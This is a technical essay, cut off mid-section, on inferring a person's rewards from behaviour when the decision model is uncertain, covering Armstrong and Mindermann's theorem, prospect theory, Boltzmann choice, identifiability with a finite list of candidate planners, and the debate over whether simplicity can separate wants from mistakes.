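# Inferring rewards from behaviour with a finite list of candidate decision models

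## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists use it to estimate how buyers would respond to a new tax and whether they would end up better off. Computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning and use it to give machines goals that nobody has managed to write down by hand. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they started independently and arrived at much the same mathematics. Researchers in both fields usually assume that people act rationally on their wants, with some randomness. People often don't, so the same behaviour can come from either a want or a mistake.

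*The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) describes a household whose insurance policy has a $1,000 deductible, the part of any claim that the household pays itself. The household has a 5% chance of a claim and would pay up to $50 more in premium to lower the deductible to $500. The lower deductible would save it $25 on average (5% of $500), so it is willing to pay twice the expected saving. The paper gives two explanations that fit this behaviour equally well. The household may know the risk is 5% and dislike large losses so much that the lower deductible is worth $50 to it. Or it may have no special dislike of losses and treat the 5% risk as if it were 10%, which would also make the lower deductible worth $50 (10% of $500).

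The dislike would have to be strong. Economists measure it with the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, roughly the rate at which an extra dollar loses value as wealth rises, and here it must be 0.00222. Someone with that coefficient at every level of wealth would refuse a coin flip that risked $313, however large the prize for winning. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, found the same problem in home-insurance data. Most customers paid well above expected value for low deductibles, and the standard model could fit those purchases only with implausibly high risk aversion. Abito and Salant (2018), in *The Effect of Product Misperception on Economic Outcomes*, report a similar pattern among television buyers who take an extended warranty. On average, these buyers pay $90 or more to cover a loss of at most $400 that happens 7% of the time.

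Anyone trying to help the household needs to know which explanation is right. Suppose the lower deductible costs $40. An adviser who thinks the household strongly dislikes losses should buy it for them. But if the household was misjudging the risk, the purchase leaves it $15 worse off on average and gives it nothing it cares about.

### Rewards, planners and compatible pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) put the problem in a general form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. They start with an environment, which consists of the states a person can be in, the actions open to them, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A separate reward assigns a number to each action in each state, representing what it is worth to the person. For choices between money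 lotteries, the reward is the utility of the outcomes.

The planner, P, is a rule that takes a reward, R, as input and returns a complete course of behaviour. It includes all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. A planner and a reward form a compatible pair if together they produce exactly the behaviour the observer saw, π, that is, if P(R) = π. The insurance example has at least two compatible pairs. One combines a sharply curved utility of money with a planner that uses the correct probability, and the other combines a straight-line utility with a planner that doubles the probability.

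A reward is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, up to differences that do not matter. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not matter because it changes no ranking. When choices follow one another over time, behaviour leaves more of the reward undetermined, even for an observer who knows the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that expert behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential" that depends on the state. The potential acts like a bonus attached to each state, which the person collects on arriving and gives back on leaving. With the right discounting, the bonuses cancel and behaviour in that environment stays the same. Observing the person in other environments can remove this kind of ambiguity. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann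 describe is worse, because it can remain however much the person is observed.

### The theorem and its one-line proof

Take any behaviour π and any reward R. Then some planner P exists for which P(R) = π.

To prove this, let P be the planner that returns π for every reward, including R. For example, a household that buys the low deductible may love money, hate money or care only about something unrelated. A planner that always buys the low deductible is consistent with all three possibilities.

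Shortage of data plays no part in this. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the environment perfectly and knows what the person would do in every state of it, so there is nothing left to learn by looking. They treat the result as a case of David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without extra assumptions. It also has a statistical version. To work out how probable a behaviour is under a given reward, one has to average over planners:

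Pr(π | R) = Σ Pr(π | R, P) · Pr(P), summed over all planners P.

The weights Pr(P) have to come from somewhere, and the behaviour does not supply them.

The second half of the theorem, which gets less attention, is that for any planner and any behaviour it can produce, some reward makes it produce that behaviour. So a researcher who assumes the wrong planner may not notice the mistake. If the planner is flexible enough, some reward will still fit the observed behaviour, and errors in the planner will become errors in the inferred reward.

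Something close to this happens with real data. Barseghyan and colleagues estimated risk aversion from the deductible choices of 4,170 households under two different assumptions. When they assumed that households used the correct claim probabilities, the coefficient of risk aversion was 0.0129. When they allowed households to distort the probabilities, it fell to 0.00064 in their main specification, a twentieth of the size. If risk aversion is the same at all levels of wealth, people with the larger coefficient would turn down any coin flip that risked $54, whatever the prize. With the smaller coefficient, that threshold is above $1,000. Both estimates came from the same purchases. The distorted-probability model fit those purchases better, but the economists could make that comparison only because they had already limited the decision models to a few forms.

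### Three degenerate pairs

Some compatible pairs are plainly silly, but three of these are worth examining because anyone can build them from the behaviour alone.

The simplest explanation combines the indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere. In this explanation, the person wants nothing and buys the low deductible as if by reflex.

Another explanation uses the greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for everything else, this planner reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. On this reading, the household buys the low deductible because it values that purchase for its own sake.

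The last explanation reverses both the planner and the reward. A reversed planner treats every reward as its negative, so it pursues what the person dislikes (−P(R) = P(−R)). If the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, the reversed greedy planner chooses the lowest reward and so reproduces the person's behaviour.

With the indifferent pair or the greedy pair, the person never makes a mistake. With the reversed greedy pair, every single act is one.

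The reversal also works on sensible pairs. If P and R are compatible with the behaviour, so are −P and −R, because the two minus signs cancel. So if the behaviour fits a believable account in which the household moderately dislikes losses and is somewhat confused about probabilities, it also fits one in which the household craves losses and is systematically bad at getting them.

### How much harm the ambiguity can do

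Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage an assistant could do when acting on a person's behalf by its regret. This is the total reward the person would have received from the best possible behaviour, minus the total they receive from what the assistant does, both counted in the person's true reward. Whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward is at least half of the largest regret that any behaviour could incur under any reward. The observer cannot rule out that reward, because every reward is compatible with what the person did. The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which proves it for a related problem where a learning machine's reward signal may be wrong in unknown ways.

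The proof plays each reward off against its mirror image. Choose the reward R for which the gap between the best and the worst achievable totals is widest. Call the best total M and the worst m, so that the largest possible regret is M − m. Say the assistant's behaviour earns v under R. It falls short of the best by M − v. Now suppose the true reward was −R. Every total changes sign, so the best achievable is −m, the assistant earns −v, and the shortfall is v − m. The two shortfalls add up to M − m, which means that at least one of them is half of M − m or more. (Everitt and colleagues work with rewards between 0 and 1, so their mirror image is 1 − R, but the steps are the same.)

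This bound describes the worst case and doesn't measure how likely that case is. Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising, since an observed signal that may be corrupted in any way has no connection with the truth. They conclude that researchers should specify how the signal relates to the truth. That seems right for planners too. The bound is a reason to assume something about them, but it doesn't establish how much to assume.

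Even when two rewards predict identical behaviour, an assistant who maximises one may drastically reduce the other. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the Armstrong and Mindermann paper, points out that in physics, by contrast, it makes no practical difference which of two theories a physicist uses if they make identical predictions.

A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the loss-craving household, however contrived it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Any pair of decision model and reward that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, and the contrived pairs add only a few lines of code to the behaviour itself. Reversing both parts of a pair adds little more than two minus signs. In any programming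 language that expresses these operations briefly, a preference for short programs therefore cannot distinguish a reward from its negative. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the contrived ones, but critics dispute this.

### Decision models: putting a value on a lottery

That leaves the planner as the place to add knowledge. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) likewise treats a correct model of the human as a means of finding the right reward. A decision model is a planner in explicit form, possibly with free parameters. The best-developed decision models concern choices between lotteries, which economists and psychologists have been modelling for decades. A lottery is any option that yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. For example, the $1,000 deductible is a lottery in which a person loses $200 with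 probability 0.95 and $1,200 with probability 0.05.

Expected utility is the oldest of the models in use. It values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes:

V = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Attitudes to risk come entirely from the shape of u. If u is a straight line, the person cares only about the average amount of money. If u flattens as wealth grows, the person will pay to avoid risk.

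People's choices violate expected utility in regular ways. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers two linked choices between bets on the Dow Jones index, and 53% of them chose a combination that is inconsistent with expected utility under any utility function. An older example from the economist Maurice Allais showed that going from a 99% chance to certainty influences people more than going from 10% to 11%, although expected utility gives the two steps equal weight.

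Rank-dependent utility keeps u and bends the probabilities. A weighting function w, which rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1, acts on cumulative probabilities. The weight on an outcome is w(the chance of doing at least this well) minus w(the chance of doing strictly better), and the value of the lottery is the sum of the utilities multiplied by these weights. The reason for the roundabout construction is that bending each probability separately can rank a lottery above another that is plainly better. Tversky and Kahneman use a weighting function with one parameter:

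w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

At γ = 1 the probabilities are undistorted, so rank-dependent utility is the same as expected utility. At γ = 0.61, their median estimate for gains, a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.19, a 50% chance 0.42 and a 90% chance 0.71. For a ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.1 and $50 with probability 0.4, the weight on $100 is 0.19, the weight on $50 is 0.42 − 0.19 = 0.23, and the weight on winning nothing is the remaining 0.58.

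Prospect theory adds a reference point. In the cumulative version of 1992, people value gains and losses measured from a neutral outcome, usually where they stand now, and final wealth drops out. The value function is

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

The exponents α and β make each further dollar gained or lost count for a little less. The factor λ makes losses weigh more than gains of the same size. Gains and losses have separate weighting functions, applied to probabilities added up from the best outcome downwards for gains and from the worst outcome upwards for losses.

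Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Over three one-hour sessions, each student chose between gambles and series of sure amounts, and they used these choices to estimate the cash value of each gamble to that student. They then fitted the model to each student separately. Both median exponents were 0.88, and the median λ was 2.25. The median weighting parameter was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. In separate questions, the median student accepted an even chance of losing $100 only if the possible win was at least $202. These numbers have become the textbook values even though the sample was small, and Tversky and Kahneman trusted the general shape of the results more than the parameter estimates.

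With a parameter of 0.69, a 5% chance of a loss is weighted as 0.11. This is close to the 10% that the household used in place of 5%, so probability weighting alone could account for most of its willingness to pay. But we can't tell from the formula which parts of prospect theory describe what the person wants. A λ of 2.25 might mean that the person really hates losing, which belongs in the reward, or that they have a bias they would rather be rid of, which belongs in the planner.

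### From values to choices

Expected utility, rank-dependent utility and prospect theory each assign a number to a lottery. None of them describes how often a person picks the option with the higher number. A person who always did so would answer the same question the same way every time, but the cash values that Tversky and Kahneman's students gave to a gamble in one session had an average correlation of only 0.55 with the values they gave to the same gamble in another.

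Boltzmann choice fills the gap. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value times a consistency parameter c:

Pr(a) = exp(c·V(a)) / Σ exp(c·V(b)), summed over all available options b.

At c = 0 the person picks at random. As c grows, the person chooses the best option more often, and in the limit always chooses it. Barseghyan and colleagues add this rule to their insurance model, with utility scaled in dollars. Their estimate for car-collision cover corresponds to c = 1/26.3, which means a person would choose an option worth $25 more than its only alternative about 72% of the time. Doubling every value while halving c leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so choices alone cannot determine the unit of the reward and the consistency parameter c separately.

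The same formula has at least three interpretations. All three predict the same choice frequencies, so those frequencies cannot show whether random-looking choices reflect wants or mistakes. Rawat and Rust trace the formula in economics to Daniel McFadden's work of the 1970s and Rust's own extension of it to sequences of choices. In Rust's version, people choose the best option every time, and their choices look random only because the researcher cannot see some temporary part of what they want. Barseghyan and colleagues describe the random term as error in evaluating utility. In inverse reinforcement learning, the formula follows from a reward for keeping one's choices varied, which Rawat and Rust find hard to justify as a description of what people care about.

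A usable candidate decision model needs both a rule for valuing options and a rule for turning those values into choices. Prospect theory provides only the first, so it has to be combined with a choice rule such as Boltzmann choice.

Researchers have usually picked one decision model and assumed that everybody follows it. A more cautious proposal is to list a few models, such as expected utility, rank-dependent utility and prospect theory, each with Boltzmann choice, and to assume only that each person follows one of them. Researchers must then infer both the model and the reward from the data. The list has only a few models but covers infinitely many planners, because γ, λ and c can each take a range of values. It is also a normative assumption that no observation of behaviour can supply. Researchers need to test whether such a short list makes the reward identifiable, and how far off the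 inferred reward is for a person whose decision model is not on the list.

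## Proofs: what a finite list rules out and what it leaves open

A candidate list narrows down the rewards because each planner may fit the observed behaviour with some rewards and not with others. Suppose a researcher knows a person's behaviour π exactly and has a list of K decision models, P₁ to P_K. For each model, the researcher collects every reward that fits:

Cₖ = {R : Pₖ(R) = π}.

If the person follows one of the listed models, their true reward lies in at least one of the sets C₁ to C_K, so the compatible rewards are the union of these sets. Without a list, every reward is compatible, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Some of the K sets may be empty, in which case the behaviour rules out the corresponding models.

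The reward is identifiable when everything in the union is the same reward, up to harmless differences such as scale. This happens exactly when two conditions hold:

- (a) Any listed model that fits the behaviour fits it with only one reward, up to harmless differences.
- (b) Any two listed models that both fit the behaviour fit it with the same reward, up to harmless differences.

These conditions are sufficient because any two rewards from the union agree, by (a) if they come from the same model and by (b) if they come from different models. Both conditions are also necessary. If either fails, two rewards that differ in a way that matters fit exactly the same behaviour, and more data of the same kind cannot separate them.

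When (a) holds and (b) fails, at most K rewards are left, which can still be useful. For the household that can buy the lower deductible for $40, turning the offer down costs $10 if it really dislikes losses, and accepting costs $15 on average if it has only misjudged the risk. An adviser who cannot tell which is true can limit the possible loss to $10 by turning the offer down. The adviser could not calculate such a limit if every reward were still compatible with the household's behaviour.

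### Three models and one set of choices

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses among the same three options, picking A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. The candidate list has three models.

Under Boltzmann choice with c = 1, the gap between two options' values is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their choice rates. A is therefore worth ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 more than B, and B is worth ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 more than C.

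The reversed version of Boltzmann choice makes each option's probability proportional to exp(−V) instead of exp(V). It fits the same rates with the sign of each value flipped, so C is the person's favourite and A their least favourite. They would then pick A 70% of the time because they tend to choose the options they value less.

In the last model, equal errors, the person picks the best option with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the others at random, each with the same chance. Rawat and Rust call this rule "ε-greedy" and describe it as a way to make a learning machine keep trying new actions. With three options, two of the three rates would have to be equal. The three rates here all differ, so no reward fits.

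| Model | Value of A minus B | Value of B minus C |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice | 1.25 | 0.69 |
| Reversed Boltzmann choice | −1.25 | −0.69 |
| Equal errors | no reward fits | no reward fits |

A list with only Boltzmann choice and equal errors makes the reward identifiable here. Adding the reversed model breaks condition (b). (In practice, rejecting the equal-errors model also takes enough data. In 100 choices, 20 picks of B against 10 of C could be luck, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. In 1,000 choices, 200 against 100 could not.)

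The answer depends on the behaviour as well as the list. If the rates had been 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, the equal-errors model would have fitted with ε = 0.3 and any reward that ranks A highest, regardless of A's lead or which of B and C the person prefers. It would therefore have failed condition (a). Boltzmann choice also fits those rates, with A ahead by 1.54 and the other two tied. Boltzmann choice fits far more kinds of behaviour than the equal-errors model, but it leaves much less doubt about the reward when it fits.

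### Why the number of models is not what matters

The proof of the two conditions does not assume that K is finite, and an infinite list can satisfy them while a short one fails.

Even a list with one entry can fail to identify the reward. The indifferent planner returns the observed behaviour for every reward, so if the list contains it, every reward is compatible with that behaviour. A more troubling failure needs two entries, a sensible planner P and its reversal −P, which fits the same behaviour with the opposite reward. The two rewards agree only if the person is indifferent between everything.

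The regret argument that applied when every planner was possible also applies to this two-entry list, because the argument requires only a reward and its negative.

An infinite list can still identify the reward up to its scale. One such list contains Boltzmann choice with every positive value of c. In the example, the value gaps become 1.25/c and 0.69/c. The reward is identifiable up to its scale because all the rewards these planners produce are positive multiples of one another.

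Most "finite" lists contain a finite number of such families. For prospect theory, the set Cₖ contains every reward that fits the behaviour for at least one setting of γ, λ and c, so condition (a) requires that no change in a parameter can have the same effect on behaviour as a change in the reward.

Loss aversion can break that requirement. Suppose the planner multiplies the utility of every loss by λ, and the reward is a utility function that may take any shape. A person with λ = 2.25 for whom losing $100 has a utility of −10 behaves exactly like a person with λ = 1 for whom it has a utility of −22.5. Gains have the same utility for both, so the two rewards are not multiples of each other and the difference is not harmless. Tversky and Kahneman could estimate λ only by assuming a symmetry that choices alone don't justify. Their formula uses the same type of curve for gains and losses, so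 that without λ a one-dollar loss would count exactly as much as a one-dollar gain.

### When one model fits with many rewards

We cannot separate the scale of the reward from c using choices, so scale is always a gap in condition (a). Researchers usually close this gap by convention. For instance, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) sets the size of the noise to 1 throughout. This doesn't affect the ranking of one person's options, but it does affect comparisons between people. Someone who picks A more often than their neighbour may want it more or may just be more consistent.

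Money can supply a common unit. Suppose adding $1 to option B lowers the logarithm of the A-to-B ratio from 1.25 to 0.75. A dollar is then worth 0.5 on this scale, and A's original lead over B is worth $2.50. This assumes that c stays the same when the stakes change and that each of those few dollars is worth the same.

A larger gap opens when choices follow one another over time. It goes by the name of reward shaping. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, let β be the factor by which the person discounts each later step, and let Φ be a potential that assigns any number to each state. The reshaped reward is

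r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β · E[Φ(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the average over where the action might lead.

The potential works like a refundable deposit. Suppose a tenant decides each month whether to live in flat X or flat Y, with β = 0.9, and Φ is 0 for X and 10 for Y. The formula subtracts 9 from the reward for moving into Y, adds 1 for each month of staying there, and adds 10 for moving back to X. A tenant who moves into Y for good loses 9 now and gains 1 every month from next month, and those gains are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 today. The deposit has a present value of zero however long the tenant stays, so it never affects a decision.

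Kang gives the general proof for Boltzmann-type behaviour. Q(s, a) is the full value of taking action a in state s, including everything that follows. Reshaping adds Φ(s) to the Q of every action available in state s. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the Boltzmann formula by the same factor, exp(Φ(s)), which cancels, so the behaviour stays the same. Kang credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with the converse, which is that when the environment and the discount factor are known, any two rewards that produce the same behaviour differ by a potential of this kind.

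With 10 states and 3 actions, the reward consists of 30 numbers. The observed choice rates supply only 20 independent numbers, because the three rates in each state must add up to 1. The 10 numbers they leave undetermined are the potential, one for each state.

A one-off choice between lotteries has no next state, so the potential only adds the same constant to every option. Reshaping is also harmless to an assistant that acts in the same environment as the person, because it changes the total reward of every plan by the same amount.

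The reshaping stops being harmless when the environment changes. Suppose half of all applications for flat Y start to fail, and the tenant loses the deposit each time one does. A tenant with the reshaped reward still gives up 9 to apply, but now gets back only 4.5 on average (half of 0.9 × 10). Each application therefore leaves them 4.5 worse off than a tenant with the original reward, so they will apply less often, even though the two tenants behaved identically before the change.

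Economists often remove the ambiguity by treating the reward of one action in each state, the anchor action, as known. In Rust's study of bus-engine replacement, which Kang uses as an example, the anchor is replacing the engine, since the cost of a new engine is part of the model. The choice rates give the gaps between actions, and the anchor supplies the one missing number per state, the level, so together they determine the whole reward.

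Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous". Suppose the tenant feels the loss of 9 and the monthly gain of 1, and a researcher sets the reward for staying put to zero in both flats. The researcher's model will fit the tenant's moves perfectly, but it will leave the deposit out of the reward and mispredict what happens when applications start to fail. Kang is right that an anchor does not worsen the fit, but this should worry anyone who wants to know the reward itself, because a wrong anchor cannot be detected from the data.

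### Observing the person in other environments

The failing applications would have shown which tenant was which, which suggests observing choices under more than one condition. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that this works for Boltzmann-type behaviour. If the researcher sees choices based on the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two environments that differ enough, the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

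The shaping formula determines what counts as "enough". A false reward that survives in both environments must be a reshaping of the true one in each, so a potential Φ in the first environment and a potential Ψ in the second must change the reward by exactly the same amounts. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this as the test for failure: if a nontrivial pair of such potentials exists, the reward is not identifiable. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the matching condition for success, which is that whenever two potentials produce the same change, at least one of them is constant.

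The example of the two flats passes the test. Staying put works the same way whether or not applications fail, so Φ and Ψ must be equal. Applying works differently in the two environments, so it can give the same change in both only if the two flats have the same potential, which means that only a constant is added to the reward.

A second environment can just as easily fail to help. Suppose two flats, Y1 and Y2, are identical, and the second environment changes only which one a successful applicant gets. The researcher can't detect a deposit of 10 on both flats in either environment. The second environment has to change something that the potential depends on, and the researcher can't always tell in advance what that is.

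These theorems also assume that the researcher knows how the person thinks the environment works. Rawat and Rust call it a strong assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The household, for example, may believe that its risk of a claim is twice what it is. If it doubles small risks in every environment, a researcher who uses the true probabilities will keep mistaking this error for a dislike of losses, even with data from new environments.

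In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) worked out what a person's behaviour in one environment, or in many, can reveal about their attitude to risk. They assume that a person maximises the expected utility of their total payoff and makes no errors. The researcher knows the payoffs and has to find the utility function, which can be any continuous curve that always rises.

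Behaviour in one environment is not enough to tell which utility function an assistant should use. Lazzati and Metelli construct cases where two utility functions fit the same behaviour but share no optimal plan once the probabilities or the payoffs change. In another case, a plan that is almost optimal under one fitting utility is far from optimal under the other. An assistant that picked a fitting utility at random could therefore serve the person badly even in the original environment.

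Behaviour in all possible environments, on the other hand, determines the utility function uniquely. Suppose we set the utility of the worst total to 0 and that of the best, say $100, to 100. We then offer the person a choice between $40 for sure and a chance of $100, and vary the chance. If they switch to the gamble when the chance passes 60%, the utility of $40 is 60. Repeating this for every amount gives the whole utility function.

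When the choices are about money, this curve is the reward, and the result shows that error-free expected utility satisfies condition (a). One can also treat the payoffs as the reward and each curve as a separate planner. Behaviour still identifies one planner, even though this infinite family is far larger than the Boltzmann family, which has a single parameter. The result depends on expected utility being the right model. If the person distorts probabilities, the 60% switching point reflects both the utility of $40 and the distortion, and separating the two requires other lotteries.

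Lazzati and Metelli also asked 15 people what they would do at each point of a five-step game with money payoffs. Ten of them gave answers that depended on how much they had already won. Standard inverse reinforcement learning models do not allow for this, because choices in those models depend only on the current state. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a list of standard models could fail to describe most people.

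Rawat and Rust describe another case where the researcher starts from a known reward. A professional tennis player who is serving wants to win the game, so economists could set the reward to 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and use the serves to infer the player's beliefs about each serve direction. In both cases the researcher fixes the reward to learn about the planner. Lazzati and Metelli say that inferring the payoffs and the risk attitude together is the most interesting and challenging problem, but they don't attempt it. Researchers who use a candidate list attempt a problem of that kind, and allow a few planners instead of one.

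### When two models fit with different rewards

Condition (b) is hard to meet when Boltzmann choice is on the list, because in a single environment it can fit almost any behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always use the logarithm of each observed choice rate as the reward. With c = 1, exponentiating these rewards gives back the observed rates. The rates in each state add up to 1, so the value of reaching any state is ln(1) = 0 and future rewards don't affect the choice. The model therefore reproduces the behaviour exactly, provided every action has a positive probability.

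A good fit is therefore no evidence that Boltzmann choice is the right model. Say a person follows the equal-errors rule, likes A best and strongly prefers B to C. They pick A 70% of the time and each of the others 15%. A researcher who uses Boltzmann choice will find a perfect fit and conclude that the person does not care whether they get B or C.

Boltzmann choice can do this only because the reward could take any value for each action in each state. If the same reward has to explain choices in two environments, the logarithms that fit one will usually not fit the other. With lotteries, a few utilities have to explain many choices, so well-chosen lotteries can expose a wrong model.

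Changing the environment can expose a reshaped reward, because reshaping depends on where each action leads. But the reversed planner with reward −R does exactly what the original planner does with R in every environment, so changing the environment can't distinguish them. If option A disappears, both predict that the person will pick B twice as often as C. If a new option D appears, their predictions still match.

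For Boltzmann choice, the reversed planner is the same formula with a negative c. A researcher who restricts c to positive numbers excludes this planner, often without comment. The restriction is a normative assumption, though a very reasonable one, since hardly anyone believes that people systematically pursue what they dislike.

Natural selection acts on what creatures do, so we can't defend the assumption by arguing that creatures who worked against their own goals would have died out. An animal that hates food and is hopeless at avoiding it eats as much as one that likes food and is good at finding it.

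Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only with four tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which fits two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want to win the money and believe, given the odds, that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want Bob to win, because she is attracted to him and hopes to flatter him, and believe, given his confidence, that he has the four tens.

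More observation seems to help here. If Alice knew that Bob's hand was weak, she would call if she wanted the money and fold if she wanted him to win. But this test works only if Alice acts in her own interest as she sees it. If she folds, she could still want the money and have a reversed planner. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people do learn what others want this way, and add that we make a huge number of normative assumptions when we do.

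They also consider looking inside Alice's head. If her decision procedure calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is high, she presumably wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when the chance is low, she presumably wants him to win. But someone has to establish which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning, because nothing in her brain labels it.

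### Expressed regret as a tie-breaker

If behaviour cannot exclude the reversed planner, we need an explicit assumption to exclude it. Armstrong has suggested one based on regret and worked through a small case with two candidate planners, a fully rational one and its reversal.

A person receives either a sword or an iPhone, each with a 50% chance, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. Their reward has one part for which gift they have and further parts for what they say. The person did not choose the gift, so their behaviour is no evidence of which one they wanted. It doesn't even show that they wanted to say what they said, because someone with a reversed planner would say the same things while wanting to say the opposite.

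If we also assume that expressions of regret reveal the true reward, it follows that the person wanted the sword. This settles the part of the reward that matters, even though both planners are still possible. With the reversed planner, the person also wanted to lie about wanting the sword but failed to.

To decide between the planners, Armstrong lets the person influence which gift they get. If they try to get the sword and later say they are happy with it, they look rational. If they try to avoid the sword but say they wanted it, they look reversed. The person now makes two decisions, so strictly the list should also include planners that are rational about getting gifts and reversed when talking about them. Armstrong suggests that a preference for simple planners could exclude these mixed cases if the experiment were repeated in many variations.

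The assumption about regret does not come from the data, since saying "I'm unhappy with it" is more behaviour for a planner to explain. It's also sometimes false, because people thank a beloved aunt for presents they don't like, and some people regret every choice they make. Armstrong accepts that the assumption holds only in some contexts and that specifying them would be complicated. Doing so would also weaken the argument that appeals to simple planners, because the assumption would no longer be simple.

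### Could simplicity do the work instead?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that a preference for simple explanations may be enough, without any normative assumption. He accepts that the contrived pairs take only a few more lines of code than the behaviour itself, but he disputes Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex.

Kokotajlo supposes that the shortest program that generates a person's behaviour applies their real planner to their real reward. Each contrived pair has to contain the behaviour, and the shortest way to write down the behaviour is then the real planner and reward. The contrived pairs would therefore all be slightly longer, and a search for the shortest pair would find the real one first.

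Armstrong and Mindermann offer three reasons for their conjecture:

- Human bias is intricate. In one well-known experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to get all such details right.
- Judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so a sensible pair must contain information that the behaviour does not.
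- Philosophers and scientists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to wants for a very long time, and nobody has found one.

Kokotajlo answers each of them. An intricate planner-reward pair can still be the shortest way to produce intricate behaviour. A program can contain more information than its output without being longer than the shortest description of that output. Physicists have not found a complete theory either, yet few people conclude that simplicity is a bad guide to physics. He adds that one can build contrived combinations of physical laws and starting conditions in the same way as contrived planners and rewards, so the argument, if it worked, would also count against using simplicity in physics.

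Armstrong replied that the two cases are different. Physicists want to predict what happens, and with unlimited data and computing power they could. But someone who can already predict everything a person does still has to split that behaviour into wants and mistakes. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, he also argues that we attribute preferences to people to find out what would satisfy them, not to predict them better.

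He also gave a more direct argument that a sensible pair takes longer to describe than the contrived ones. From a sensible pair, one can calculate how far each of the person's actions falls short of the best one, which gives a long and irregular table of biases. The contrived pairs give only a trivial table, with either no mistakes or the same mistake at every step. Since the sensible pair contains the information for this complex table as well as for the person's behaviour, it must be longer, unless there is some simple way to work out the biases from the behaviour.

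Kokotajlo objected that this assumes its conclusion, because if he is right, there is a simple way. Armstrong agreed that a simple way might exist, but took nobody having found one as evidence against it. Kokotajlo's argument is stronger on this point, because the conjecture remains unproved and a failure to find a short program is weak evidence that none exists.

Armstrong pointed out that length barely separates a reward from its negative, because a sensible pair and its reversal are nearly the same length, however long the contrived pairs are. Kokotajlo replied that the small difference still matters, because one can add two cancelling minus signs to any theory and a search for the shortest will leave them out.

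But the reversed pair can be written without two extra minus signs. In the example with three options, Boltzmann choice fits with values of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 for A, B and C. The reversed model fits with 0, 1.25 and 1.95, which are just as short to write down. The only difference is whether the planner is more likely to choose options with high numbers or low ones. Engineers write programs that minimise a loss as readily as programs that maximise a reward, and which of the two is shorter depends on the programming language. A preference for short programs would therefore make the conclusion about what the person wants depend on that language too.

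Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Kokotajlo suggested also counting the time a program takes to run, since brains are finite. Armstrong and Mindermann had already extended their result to such measures. The result carries over directly for the indifferent planner, and for the other two contrived pairs if planners can read the code that computes the reward.

Kokotajlo himself suspects that simplicity will not be enough, though for a different reason. He expects the best explanation of human behaviour to come from a better theory of the brain, one with many interacting parts and no clean division into a planner and a reward. People would then have to argue about which parts an assistant should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on.

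## Proofs: which choices tell the models apart

The choices a researcher offers partly determine whether a candidate list leaves one possible reward or several. Some collections of lotteries cannot distinguish two decision models, however many choices a person makes, though adding a single lottery is sometimes enough to distinguish them.

### Lotteries with one prize

The simplest lotteries pay a prize of x dollars with probability p and nothing otherwise. Suppose Nora and Paul choose only between lotteries of this kind and make no errors. Nora maximises expected utility, and her utility of x dollars is x^0.756, so each further dollar is worth a little less to her. Paul's utility is simply the number of dollars, but he gives a probability p the weight p^1.32. (The exponent is 1/0.756.)

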